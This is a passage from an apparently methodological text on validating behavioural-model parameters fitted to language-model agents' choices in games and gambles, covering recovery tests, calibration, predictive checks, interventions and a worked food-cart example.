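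In Helzner's artificial task, the 90 per cent credible interval for α contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulations, the expected number. The average error was small, but when α was very high, the prior pulled the estimate towards its centre and the interval was wide. Recovery was also good at the scale of the real tasks, but with only 20 simulations for each combination of language model and task, the test could detect only large errors.

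The fitting recovered beliefs and utilities poorly because they affect choices only through their product. Suppose an agent is certain that a claim will lead to the middle outcome, whose utility is 0.5, so the claim's expected utility is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if the agent valued the middle outcome at 0.625 but gave it an 80 per cent chance, and otherwise expected the worst outcome, whose utility is 0. Choices involving other options would partly distinguish these two cases, but the fitting can usually adjust the beliefs about those options as well.

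Parameters usually get harder to recover as a model gains more of them. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied people who chose between two ways of paying themselves and a passive partner. They compared 526 formulas for how much a person values each split, took the best formula for each number of parameters, and simulated 73 people making 60 choices each. The table gives the correlation between true and recovered values, averaged over each formula's parameters.

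| Number of parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The decline is not steady, because each column is a different formula and some formulas separate their parameters better than others. The seven-parameter formula, which had the best BIC on the human data, averaged 0.63, but its parameters differed widely. The weight on the partner's payoff recovered with a correlation of 0.86, while the exponent that bends the value of one's own payoff reached only 0.39, so true differences between people account for about 15 per cent of the variation in its estimates. A researcher could reasonably rank people by their estimated weight on the partner's payoff, but not by their estimated exponent.

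Averages over many people can be more trustworthy than the individual estimates. Stanley and colleagues simulated people with the values they had fitted to their participants. Refitting the model to the simulated choices gave almost the same average exponent on the partner's payoff, though individual estimates were only moderately accurate. Researchers studying one AI agent have no group to average over, but they can collect far more choices from that agent, and they can use a recovery test to find out how many they need.

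A high correlation between true and estimated parameter values can also overstate how accurate the estimates are. The correlation would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true value. It also depends on how widely the true values vary. Stanley and colleagues drew theirs evenly from the whole permitted range, so if real agents vary less, errors of the same size will hide more of the differences between them. Even a good result cannot show that a real agent follows the model, because a recovery test uses simulated agents that follow it exactly.

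### Identifiable but not precisely estimable

Even an identifiable parameter may not be precisely estimable from the data at hand. Helzner shows how much identifiability and precise estimability can differ by adding a second type of choice, between lotteries whose chances are stated, so that the agent's beliefs no longer matter. If an agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, the middle outcome must have a utility of 0.5. Helzner proves that lotteries of this kind, if varied enough, identify all the utilities.

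The proof made almost no practical difference in 100 simulated experiments. Helzner compared 50 choices of the original type with a mix of 25 such choices and 25 lotteries. Adding the lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by 0.8 per cent and did not change the size of the errors. It did not detectably improve the estimate of α either, whereas raising the number of original choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in α by 27 per cent. Lotteries designed to separate the utilities might do better, but Helzner did not test any.

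In the real tasks, no amount of data would be enough to identify the beliefs. Each task has 30 claims or gambles, so choices can reveal at most 29 independent differences in expected utility, but the beliefs depend on 64 free weights in the insurance task and 96 in the gambles. The artificial task had ten free weights and up to 14 differences, so beliefs were identifiable but still poorly estimated. A wide interval looks much the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. More choices would eventually help in the artificial task, while in the real ones the researcher would need different choices or a simpler model, as with level-0 play and errors in the level-k model.

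Choices reveal only the product of α and the difference in expected utility between options. An α of 20 with options 0.2 apart predicts the same behaviour as an α of 40 with options 0.1 apart. Simulations can still recover α, though not the expected utilities it multiplies, because the simulated agents are drawn from a prior on beliefs and utilities that makes some differences more likely than others. Helzner attributes the good recovery of α to this prior and design and does not claim that it must hold elsewhere. If a real agent saw larger differences between claims than the prior makes likely, the estimate of its α would be too high.

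### Recovering the right model

Model recovery asks whether the procedure for choosing between models picks the right one when the researcher knows which model produced the data. Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 people whose choices followed the winning seven-parameter formula, then ran their whole comparison of 526 formulas. The true formula came first whenever each simulated person had more than 76 games, and the real participants had about 120. (A figure caption puts the threshold at 16 games, a number that was not among the sizes tested.)

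Stanley and colleagues fitted separate values for each participant, so the seven-parameter formula used at least 511 fitted numbers, but their BIC penalised only seven. Each extra parameter added a penalty of about 8.8 points for the whole group. Yet even a parameter that describes nothing real improves each person's fit slightly by chance, typically by about one point on the same scale, or around 73 points for 73 people. The score is therefore biased towards complicated formulas. Simulating data from a complicated formula will not expose this bias, and the published simulation concentrated on the formula that had won. Simulating people who follow a two- or three-parameter formula would be a better test, since the procedure might well pick a larger one.

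Even a sound procedure can only choose from the models it is given. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two formulas instead of one, the second, which values payoffs as gains or losses around a midpoint, better described 37 of the 73 participants. Both formulas have a weight on one's own payoff, but it is a different quantity in each. For an AI agent, a researcher choosing between QLk and Poisson-QCH should simulate choices from each and compare both models on each set of simulated choices. If the comparison favours Poisson-QCH even when QLk produced the choices, then the same result on real data is weak evidence about how the agent reasons.

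### A calibration test that uninformative data can pass

Simulation-based calibration tests whether posterior distributions represent uncertainty accurately. The researcher draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, calculates the posterior and records where the true value ranks among the posterior samples. After many repetitions, the ranks should be evenly spread. If the true value falls at the extremes too often, the posteriors are too narrow.

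Wright and Leyton-Brown tested their QLk sampler with a simpler version, which only counted how often the 95 per cent interval contained the true value. Their lowest count was 93 out of 100. A correct sampler would score that low or lower on any one parameter about a quarter of the time, so this result gives no cause for concern.

Helzner ran 999 repetitions, and the ranks for sensitivity, beliefs and utilities were all consistent with an even spread. Beliefs and utilities passed even though the data contained little information about either. A parameter would pass even if the data contained no information about it, because the correct posterior would then be identical to the prior. The true values are also drawn from the prior, so their ranks would be evenly spread. Similarly, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of days.

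One has to compare the width of the posterior with that of the prior to find out whether the data are informative. In Helzner's real data, the standard deviation of log α fell from 0.75 in the prior to between 0.21 and 0.29 in every condition, so the choices narrowed down α considerably. The ranks are also computed for one parameter at a time, so they can miss errors in how the posterior links two parameters. They can still reveal faulty code or a sampler that explores the wrong region, and both are worth finding before looking at an agent.

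### Can the fitted model reproduce the real choices?

Unlike the checks so far, a posterior predictive check does not assume that the model is true. It simulates choices from the fitted model and tests whether the real choices are typical of the simulated ones. Helzner compared three summaries: the log-likelihood, how often the most common choice occurred, and the average probability the model gave to the chosen option. Each comparison yields a p-value, and a value near 0 or 1 indicates a misfit. All 60 p-values, three for each of 20 conditions, lay between 0.32 and 0.66.

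That result rules out a gross misfit, but the model was very flexible. With 32 numbers describing each of only 30 items, the fitted weights can give the items any pattern of beliefs. An agent that dislikes gambles with unclear chances could look like one that thinks their odds are poor and responds to those odds very consistently. Helzner accepts that the model cannot distinguish the two. None of the three summaries directly measures whether errors become rarer as the gap in expected utility grows, which is the behaviour α is named for. A researcher could check this behaviour for λ in a game by grouping choices by payoff gap and comparing real and simulated error rates in each group.

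*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* uses summaries of behaviour that are more informative about the parameters. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time. The player presses buttons for between two and 15 rounds, then names the biased one. The fitted behavioural model's parameters include how past evidence is weighted, how strongly evidence guides each press, how sharply the final answer follows the evidence, and how often the player repeats the last press. The study simulated whole games from each fitted model and measured how much success the simulated player lost through poor button presses and through poor final answers. Across 38 players, simulated and real losses had a correlation of 0.75 for button presses and 0.95 for final answers. The fitting maximised the probability of individual choices, which did not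 guarantee that the simulations would reproduce either loss.

### Fitting again, and fitting other games

Repeating a fit with different starting points or data shows whether the fitted values depend on them. The button study fitted each player 15 times, using five starting points for each of three splits of the data. It also simulated choices from the fitted values and recovered those values with another 15 fits. It plots the results but doesn't report recovery coefficients. Any two of the three training sets share half their games, so agreement among the fits is better evidence that the search is stable than that a new set of games would give similar values.

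The study warns that its memory parameter is hard to identify for players who choose almost at random, and its fitted values support this. The parameter is 0 for a player who weighs all evidence equally and negative for one who relies on early evidence. Three of the language models have values below −1.8, while the rest lie between −0.65 and 0.65. The final answers of those three hardly follow the evidence, with a sharpness of 0.25 or less compared with 1.7 for people. Their negative values don't reliably show that they cling to first impressions, because it is difficult to measure how a player weighs evidence when the evidence barely affects the answer. The same problem arose with τ in Poisson-QCH when the precision was close to zero.

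Helzner refitted all 20 conditions with stricter sampler settings, and the estimates of α barely changed. Altering the prior on α in three ways did not affect the conclusions about temperature either. But every temperature condition used the same 30 claims or the same 30 gambles, so the results might be peculiar to those items, and refitting could not reveal that. Stability across games is a stricter test, which o1's τ failed. Failing it does not always discredit a parameter, since an agent may really reason more in some games than in others, but it does mean that a single value should not be reported as a property of the agent.

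### Changing one thing about the agent

If a parameter measures one feature of an agent, an intervention on that feature should change that parameter and not the others. Simulation can first show how such a change would affect behaviour. The button study altered one parameter at a time in its model of an optimal player. Reducing the sharpness of the final answer raised losses from poor answers by 39 percentage points and did not affect the button presses. Reducing the influence of evidence on each press raised losses from poor presses by seven points and did not affect losses from poor answers. Distorting memory raised both losses. Changing each parameter therefore affects behaviour differently, which is necessary for telling the parameters apart in a real experiment.

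Helzner intervened by varying the sampling temperature. Raising the temperature should lower α. Each language model answered 300 questions per task at each of five temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude. The table shows the change in α per unit increase in temperature, with 90 per cent credible intervals.

| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
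| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

For GPT-4o, α fell in both tasks as temperature rose, as one would expect from its name. If precision were inversely proportional to temperature, the simplest relationship between them, α in the gambles would have dropped to a fifth of its value between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.5, but the median only halved, from 107 to 52.

The Claude results are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The flat estimate for Claude therefore does not establish that temperature has no effect on the model. The probability that GPT-4o's slope in that task is steeper than Claude's is 82 per cent, which is too low to establish that the two differ.

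Even the GPT-4o result does not show that temperature changed only α. Beliefs and utilities were measured too poorly to tell whether they stayed the same. Temperature also affected the written assessments used to infer beliefs, because Helzner generated a new set at each temperature. Noisier assessments could lower α even if the agent chose just as carefully as before. Using the same assessments at every temperature would rule out that explanation.

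Some interventions are too broad to check what a single parameter measures. In the button study, turning on extended reasoning, in which the language model writes at length before answering, changed several parameters together. In GPT-5, the sharpness of the final answer rose from 0.67 to 2.06, while the tendency to repeat the last press fell from 1.45 to almost the lowest value the fit allowed. Extended reasoning may well affect both, but the experiment cannot show that either parameter is correctly named, because a general improvement would be compatible with almost any set of names. A narrower test of the repetition parameter would be to shuffle the button labels between rounds, which should disrupt a habit of pressing the same letter without affecting the model's use of evidence.

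### Asking for beliefs directly

The strongest support for a parameter's name comes from a measure that was not used in the fitting, such as the response times that Zhu and colleagues compared with precision. When a parameter stands for a belief, researchers can ask people directly what they believe. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, people alternated between making choices and privately predicting other people's choices, and the researchers fitted each set of responses separately. In the choices, the average weight on dislike of being ahead of one's partner was 0.26, and the weight on dislike of being behind was 0.02. In the predictions, the weights were −0.04 for being ahead and 0.20 for being behind. No parameter fitted to people's choices was reliably correlated with its counterpart in their predictions, so people were not simply ascribing their own preferences to others, and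 a researcher who inferred their beliefs from their choices alone would have been wrong.

Asking players to predict their opponents' choices could help settle what QLk's low belief parameter, $\lambda_{1(2)}$, means, because players with different beliefs could have the same fitted value. In the earlier example, at a payoff gap of 40 cents, a player who underestimates the precision of level-1 opponents would still expect them to pick the better action 96 per cent of the time. A player who thinks that half of all opponents choose at random would predict 75 per cent, whether the gap was 40 cents or 100.

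An AI agent can make its prediction in a separate conversation, so that the question does not influence its choice. The researcher then has to check whether the choices are good responses to the stated predictions. If they are not, the agent may be producing its predictions and choices in different ways, in which case the predictions don't show what it believed when it chose. Stated predictions are also noisy. Stanley and colleagues point out that their randomness parameter for predictions combines how erratic people think others are with how erratic their own answers are.

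With open-weight language models, researchers can also check a fitted parameter against the model's internal activity. The button study recorded this activity in gpt-oss-20b and compared it with the states that the fitted behavioural model predicted. In one example game, the evidence shifted from button C to button A around round 11. With extended reasoning, the activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A by round 14. With little reasoning, it stayed near the C pattern, as the fitted memory parameter implied. The study describes this as a correlation. The patterns were averages over rounds in which the agent chose each button, so they may reflect the coming choice more than any belief about which button is biased.

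### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may help researchers check the agents' fitted levels. Burchardi and Penczynski estimated the share of level-0 players from the messages that people sent to their teammates, and a researcher could classify an agent's written reasoning in the same way. A text that predicts the opponent's move and then chooses a reply describes one more step of reasoning than a text that considers only the agent's own payoffs. If an agent has a fitted level of two but never mentions what the opponent might expect, either the level or the text is misleading.

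The amount a model writes is a poor measure of how much its reasoning helps. In the button task, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing a button and 2,000 to 5,000 when giving its final answer. Yet across the language models tested, extended reasoning improved the final answers much more than the button choices. The content of the reasoning can also mislead because, according to the button study, it may differ from the process that produces the answer.

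Text that doesn't mention the opponent is also weak evidence that the agent did not consider the opponent, because a small matrix game may need so little calculation that a strong model can solve it without writing anything down.

A researcher can also edit the text to test whether it affects the agent's choice. Suppose an agent writes that the other vendor will probably go to the square and then chooses the side street. The researcher can replace "the square" with "the side street" and let the agent continue from there. If the agent now chooses the square, the written prediction affects what it does. If it still chooses the side street, it may have made the choice in some other way, in which case counting the steps in the text would not reveal its level.

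## When prediction and plausibility disagree, which model should be used?

Sometimes a model predicts unseen choices well while one of its parameters fails the plausibility checks. Economists and statisticians have argued for decades about whether that failure matters. The answer depends mostly on what the researcher will use the model for.

### The case for prediction alone

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) argued that the only test of a theory is how well it predicts what it sets out to explain. In his best-known example, an observer predicts an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion before each one. Players don't do this, but they wouldn't be experts unless they could somehow reach nearly the same result. By this argument, a fitted belief that no real player holds is not an objection to QLk as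 long as QLk predicts play.

Friedman also limited the argument by counting a statement of where a formula works as part of the hypothesis. For example, the usual formula for falling bodies ignores air resistance, so it works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather. The billiard example also depends on skill, because practice keeps an expert's shots close to the best ones however the expert chooses them. Training may do the same for an AI agent on tasks like those it was trained on, but there is less reason to expect this on unfamiliar tasks.

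Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made a similar case to statisticians, who often fit a model and then read its coefficients as facts about the world. A researcher who wants to use five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from. Many of the resulting models may predict almost equally well but imply different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman advised finding the most accurate predictor first and trying to understand it afterwards.

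He illustrated this with data on 155 hepatitis patients. Predicting that every patient would survive was wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time, and its coefficients indicated that variables 7 and 11 were important. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was wrong 12.3 per cent of the time and indicated that variables 12 and 17 were important. A forest using either of those two variables alone was wrong 14.3 per cent of the time.

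This is a good reason not to interpret a model that predicts poorly, but a weaker reason to trust the parameters of one that predicts well. In Breiman's own example of the 140,000 sets, accurate models contradict each other, so accuracy alone cannot determine which of them is right.

### The case for meaningful parameters

In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a purely empirical method may be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in flood forecasting. But he noted that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used 10 per cent fewer X-rays. He thought such predictions became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

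Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why a model can forecast well for years and then fail when a government changes its policy. The large economic models of the time treated their parameters as fixed. But people's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas discusses a theory in which people spend a fraction $k$ of the income they regard as lasting. A researcher who fits spending to total income then finds the slope

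$$k\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting income})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting income})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{temporary income})}.$$

Suppose that $k$ is 0.9 and that lasting changes make up 80 per cent of the variance in income. The slope is 0.72, so an extra dollar of income goes with 72 cents of extra spending. If the government starts making frequent one-off payments and the lasting share drops to 40 per cent, the slope falls to 0.36. Forecasts based on the old slope would then predict twice as much extra spending per dollar as actually occurs, although every household still follows the same rule.

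Lucas's critique led many economists to look for "deep" parameters, which describe people's goals and constraints and should therefore stay the same when policy changes. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) replied that this stability has to be tested. Using American data from 1966 to 1997, they compared equations based on forward-looking, optimising behaviour with equations based only on past values. The backward-looking equations fitted much better, and some of the forward-looking models appeared less stable when monetary policy changed. A parameter can therefore have a good theory behind it and still be a poor guide to new conditions. Estrella and Fuhrer add that even a model that stayed stable through past changes might fail in a future one.

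The two tests can also disagree because the researcher has too little data. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, uses a standard formula for a model's expected squared error:

$$\text{expected error} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f).$$

The first term is noise that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using the wrong model, and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)$ is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone who wants an explanation tries to minimise bias, while someone who wants a forecast tries to minimise the sum of all three terms.

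Suppose the correct model of an agent has five parameters, no bias and an estimation variance of 4, while a wrong model with two parameters has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1. The wrong model predicts better because its avoidable error (squared bias plus variance) is 2 instead of 4. With ten times as many games, the variances fall to 0.4 and 0.1, and the correct model predicts better, with an avoidable error of 0.4 instead of 1.1. A researcher who tested few games and chose the model that predicted better could therefore reject the correct one.

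Shmueli also values prediction as a tool for building theories, because an accurate predictor with no theory behind it shows how much an explanation still misses. Checking whether a model's parameters are plausible can also improve prediction. For example, QLk's odd parameters led Wright and Leyton-Brown to a simpler model that predicted better.

### How well do fitted models carry over?

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well models fitted in one setting predict in another. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 papers. Each person had stated the guaranteed amount they valued as much as a gamble with two possible prizes. The study compared two economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible machine-learning methods, random forests and kernel regression.

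When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested models within the same group, both machine-learning methods predicted better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margins were small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 per cent higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21 per cent higher.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another, for every pair of groups. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods reached when fitted directly to the target group. A ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90 per cent of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods sometimes predicted the new group almost as well as possible, but the forest did much worse in its bad cases. The difference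 was smaller when the methods were fitted to three groups instead of one.

The machine-learning methods failed mainly when the gambles changed. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in which nearly everyone valued the same 27 gambles, and all the methods had indistinguishable transfer errors among these groups. A simple example from the paper illustrates the problem. If people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, expected utility and a decision tree can both fit that value exactly. People value a second gamble, which pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.80 for it, because the fitted attitude to risk applies to any gamble, while the tree predicts $3 because that is the only value in its training data.

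If the same holds for play in games, an economic structure should help most when an AI agent faces new payoffs. It should help less when a developer releases a new version and the games stay the same, because every method was fitted to the old version. Andrews and colleagues suggest measuring the resulting loss of accuracy by dividing the error of the old fitted model by the error of the same model refitted to the new data. A researcher with data from several past releases could calculate this ratio for each one and learn how quickly fitted values go out of date.

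These results do not establish that the parameters of prospect theory measure what they are named after. A formula can predict well in new settings because it has roughly the right shape, even if the quantity called "probability weighting" reflects something else.

### Matching the model to its use

| Use | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the same agent in the same kind of game | Accuracy on held-out games and wordings |
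| Forecasting after payoffs or opponents change | The same, plus accuracy in a test where that feature changed, and a parameter for that feature that responds as its name implies |
| Forecasting a new version of the language model | New choices from that version, with the old values only as a starting point |
| Comparing two agents' precision or depth | The same prompts for both agents, a good fit to both, and parameters that simulations can recover |
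| Making safety claims about an agent's dispositions | All of the above, plus evidence that did not enter the fit and choices made in ordinary tasks |

Comparing two agents requires a model that fits both well. Otherwise, one agent may rank lower on λ, and so appear less rational, only because it has a preference that the model leaves out.

Safety warnings and reassurances need different evidence. If a model has accurately predicted harmful choices in the past, its next prediction of harm is a reason to act even if nobody can interpret its parameters. A reassurance usually relies on a parameter to cover situations that nobody has tested, as when someone says that an agent will not exploit others because it puts a high weight on their payoffs. If the weight actually measures something else, the reassurance has no basis in those situations.

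### An evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to decide where to send its food cart. A rival's cart earns 25 cents per customer in the square and 20 in the side street, wherever the company's cart goes. The company's cart earns $S$ cents in the side street. In the square it earns $H$ cents if the rival is in the side street and 30 cents less if the rival is in the square too. A researcher varies $H$ and $S$ from game to game.

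There are two candidate models. In the "belief model", the agent expects the rival to be in the square with probability $q$ and responds with precision λ, except in a share $r$ of replies, which are random. The "order model" adds a bonus $b$ for whichever place the prompt lists first. When that is the square, the order model predicts

$$\Pr(\text{square}) = \frac{r}{2} + \frac{1-r}{1+e^{-[\lambda(H-30q-S)+b]}}, \qquad 1-r=(1-\alpha_0)(1-\epsilon).$$

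When the prompt lists the side street first, $b$ is subtracted instead. The belief model is the special case where $b$ is zero. Before collecting any data, the researcher writes down what each parameter means and which values would make sense.

| Parameter | Meaning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | How likely the agent thinks the rival is to be in the square | 0.5 to 1, since the rival earns more there |
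| λ | How strongly each cent of difference affects the choice | 0.1 to 0.5, so that an option worth 10 cents more wins 73 to 99 per cent of the time |
| $\alpha_0$ | Share of replies at level 0, which ignore the payoffs | Below 5%, since the agent writes out its reasoning |
| $\epsilon$ | Share of the other replies that slip and end in a random choice | Below 5% |
| $b$ | Pull of the place listed first | Zero if the agent ignores the order |

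The researcher writes each of 40 games in 12 wordings and collects ten replies to every prompt. She fits both models to 30 of the games in nine of the wordings, then scores them on the other ten games in the other three wordings. All 12 wordings happen to list the square first.

The two models score exactly the same. In the game where $H$ is 40 and $S$ is 20, for example, the agent chooses the square 90 per cent of the time, and both models predict this. The belief model has one fewer parameter, so anyone who cared only about prediction would choose it. But its posterior for $q$ runs from 0.17 to 0.23, with a median of 0.20, which means the agent would have to believe that the rival avoids the better place four times out of five.

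The order model's posterior shows what has gone wrong. Its $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, and each value comes with its own $b$. This happens because

$$\lambda(H-30q-S)+b = \lambda\left(H-30\left[q-\frac{b}{30\lambda}\right]-S\right).$$

When the square is always listed first, a tendency to choose the first-listed place looks exactly like a belief that the rival will stay away. With λ at 0.2 and $b$ at 3, a true belief of 0.70 looks like 0.20. The researcher can confirm this by simulating an agent with those values and fitting the belief model, which fits very well but estimates $q$ at about 0.20. The interval around this estimate is narrow only because the model assumes that order has no effect.

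Einsiedler proposes scoring a theory at plausible parameter values, which would also have revealed the problem. With $q$ limited to between 0.5 and 1 and the other parameters at their fitted values, the belief model predicts at most 71 per cent in the example game, well below the actual 90.

A better model can replace an implausible parameter value with a plausible one. The researcher runs the games again with the side street listed first. In the example game, the agent chooses the square only 9 per cent of the time. The belief model still predicts 90 per cent, and it gives the actual choices a typical probability of 12 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Without the random replies, the log odds of choosing the square are 2.8 when it is listed first and −3.2 when it is listed second. Half the difference is $b$, which is 3. The midpoint, −0.2, must equal $0.2 \times (40 -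 30q - 20)$, so $q$ is 0.70. This is within the expected range, and when the researcher asks the agent in separate conversations how often the rival will choose the square, its answers average about 70 per cent.

She then tests both models on a prompt that neither was fitted to. It lists the square first again but says that the rival always goes there, which should raise $q$ to 1. The belief model predicts that the agent will choose the square 16 per cent of the time, down from 90, and the order model predicts 71 per cent. The agent chooses it 69 per cent of the time. The belief model had predicted perfectly under the original conditions, but it greatly overestimated how much the agent would respond to information about the rival.

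The random share $r$ is 10 per cent in every condition. As in the level-k model, level-0 replies and slips look the same here, so collecting more choices could not separate them. Unless the agent's written reasoning shows whether it compared the payoffs, the researcher should report only their combined share, without claiming how many replies are at level 0.

The precision, λ, is 0.20 in both models, and fitting them to data simulated with known values of λ recovers those values accurately. As the payoff gap grows, the agent chooses the lower-valued place less often, until it does so only in its random replies. The researcher's separate estimates of λ for each listing order, for the new rival and with every payoff doubled all lie between 0.19 and 0.21. She should accept that λ measures how strongly this agent responds to money in these games. The result applies to this version of the agent,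 at this temperature and over this range of payoffs.

The company can keep using the belief model if its prompt will always list the square first and nothing about the rival will change. For any other forecast, it should use the order model. It should also stop listing the square first in every prompt, because the order of two words affects where the cart goes more than most of the payoff differences do.
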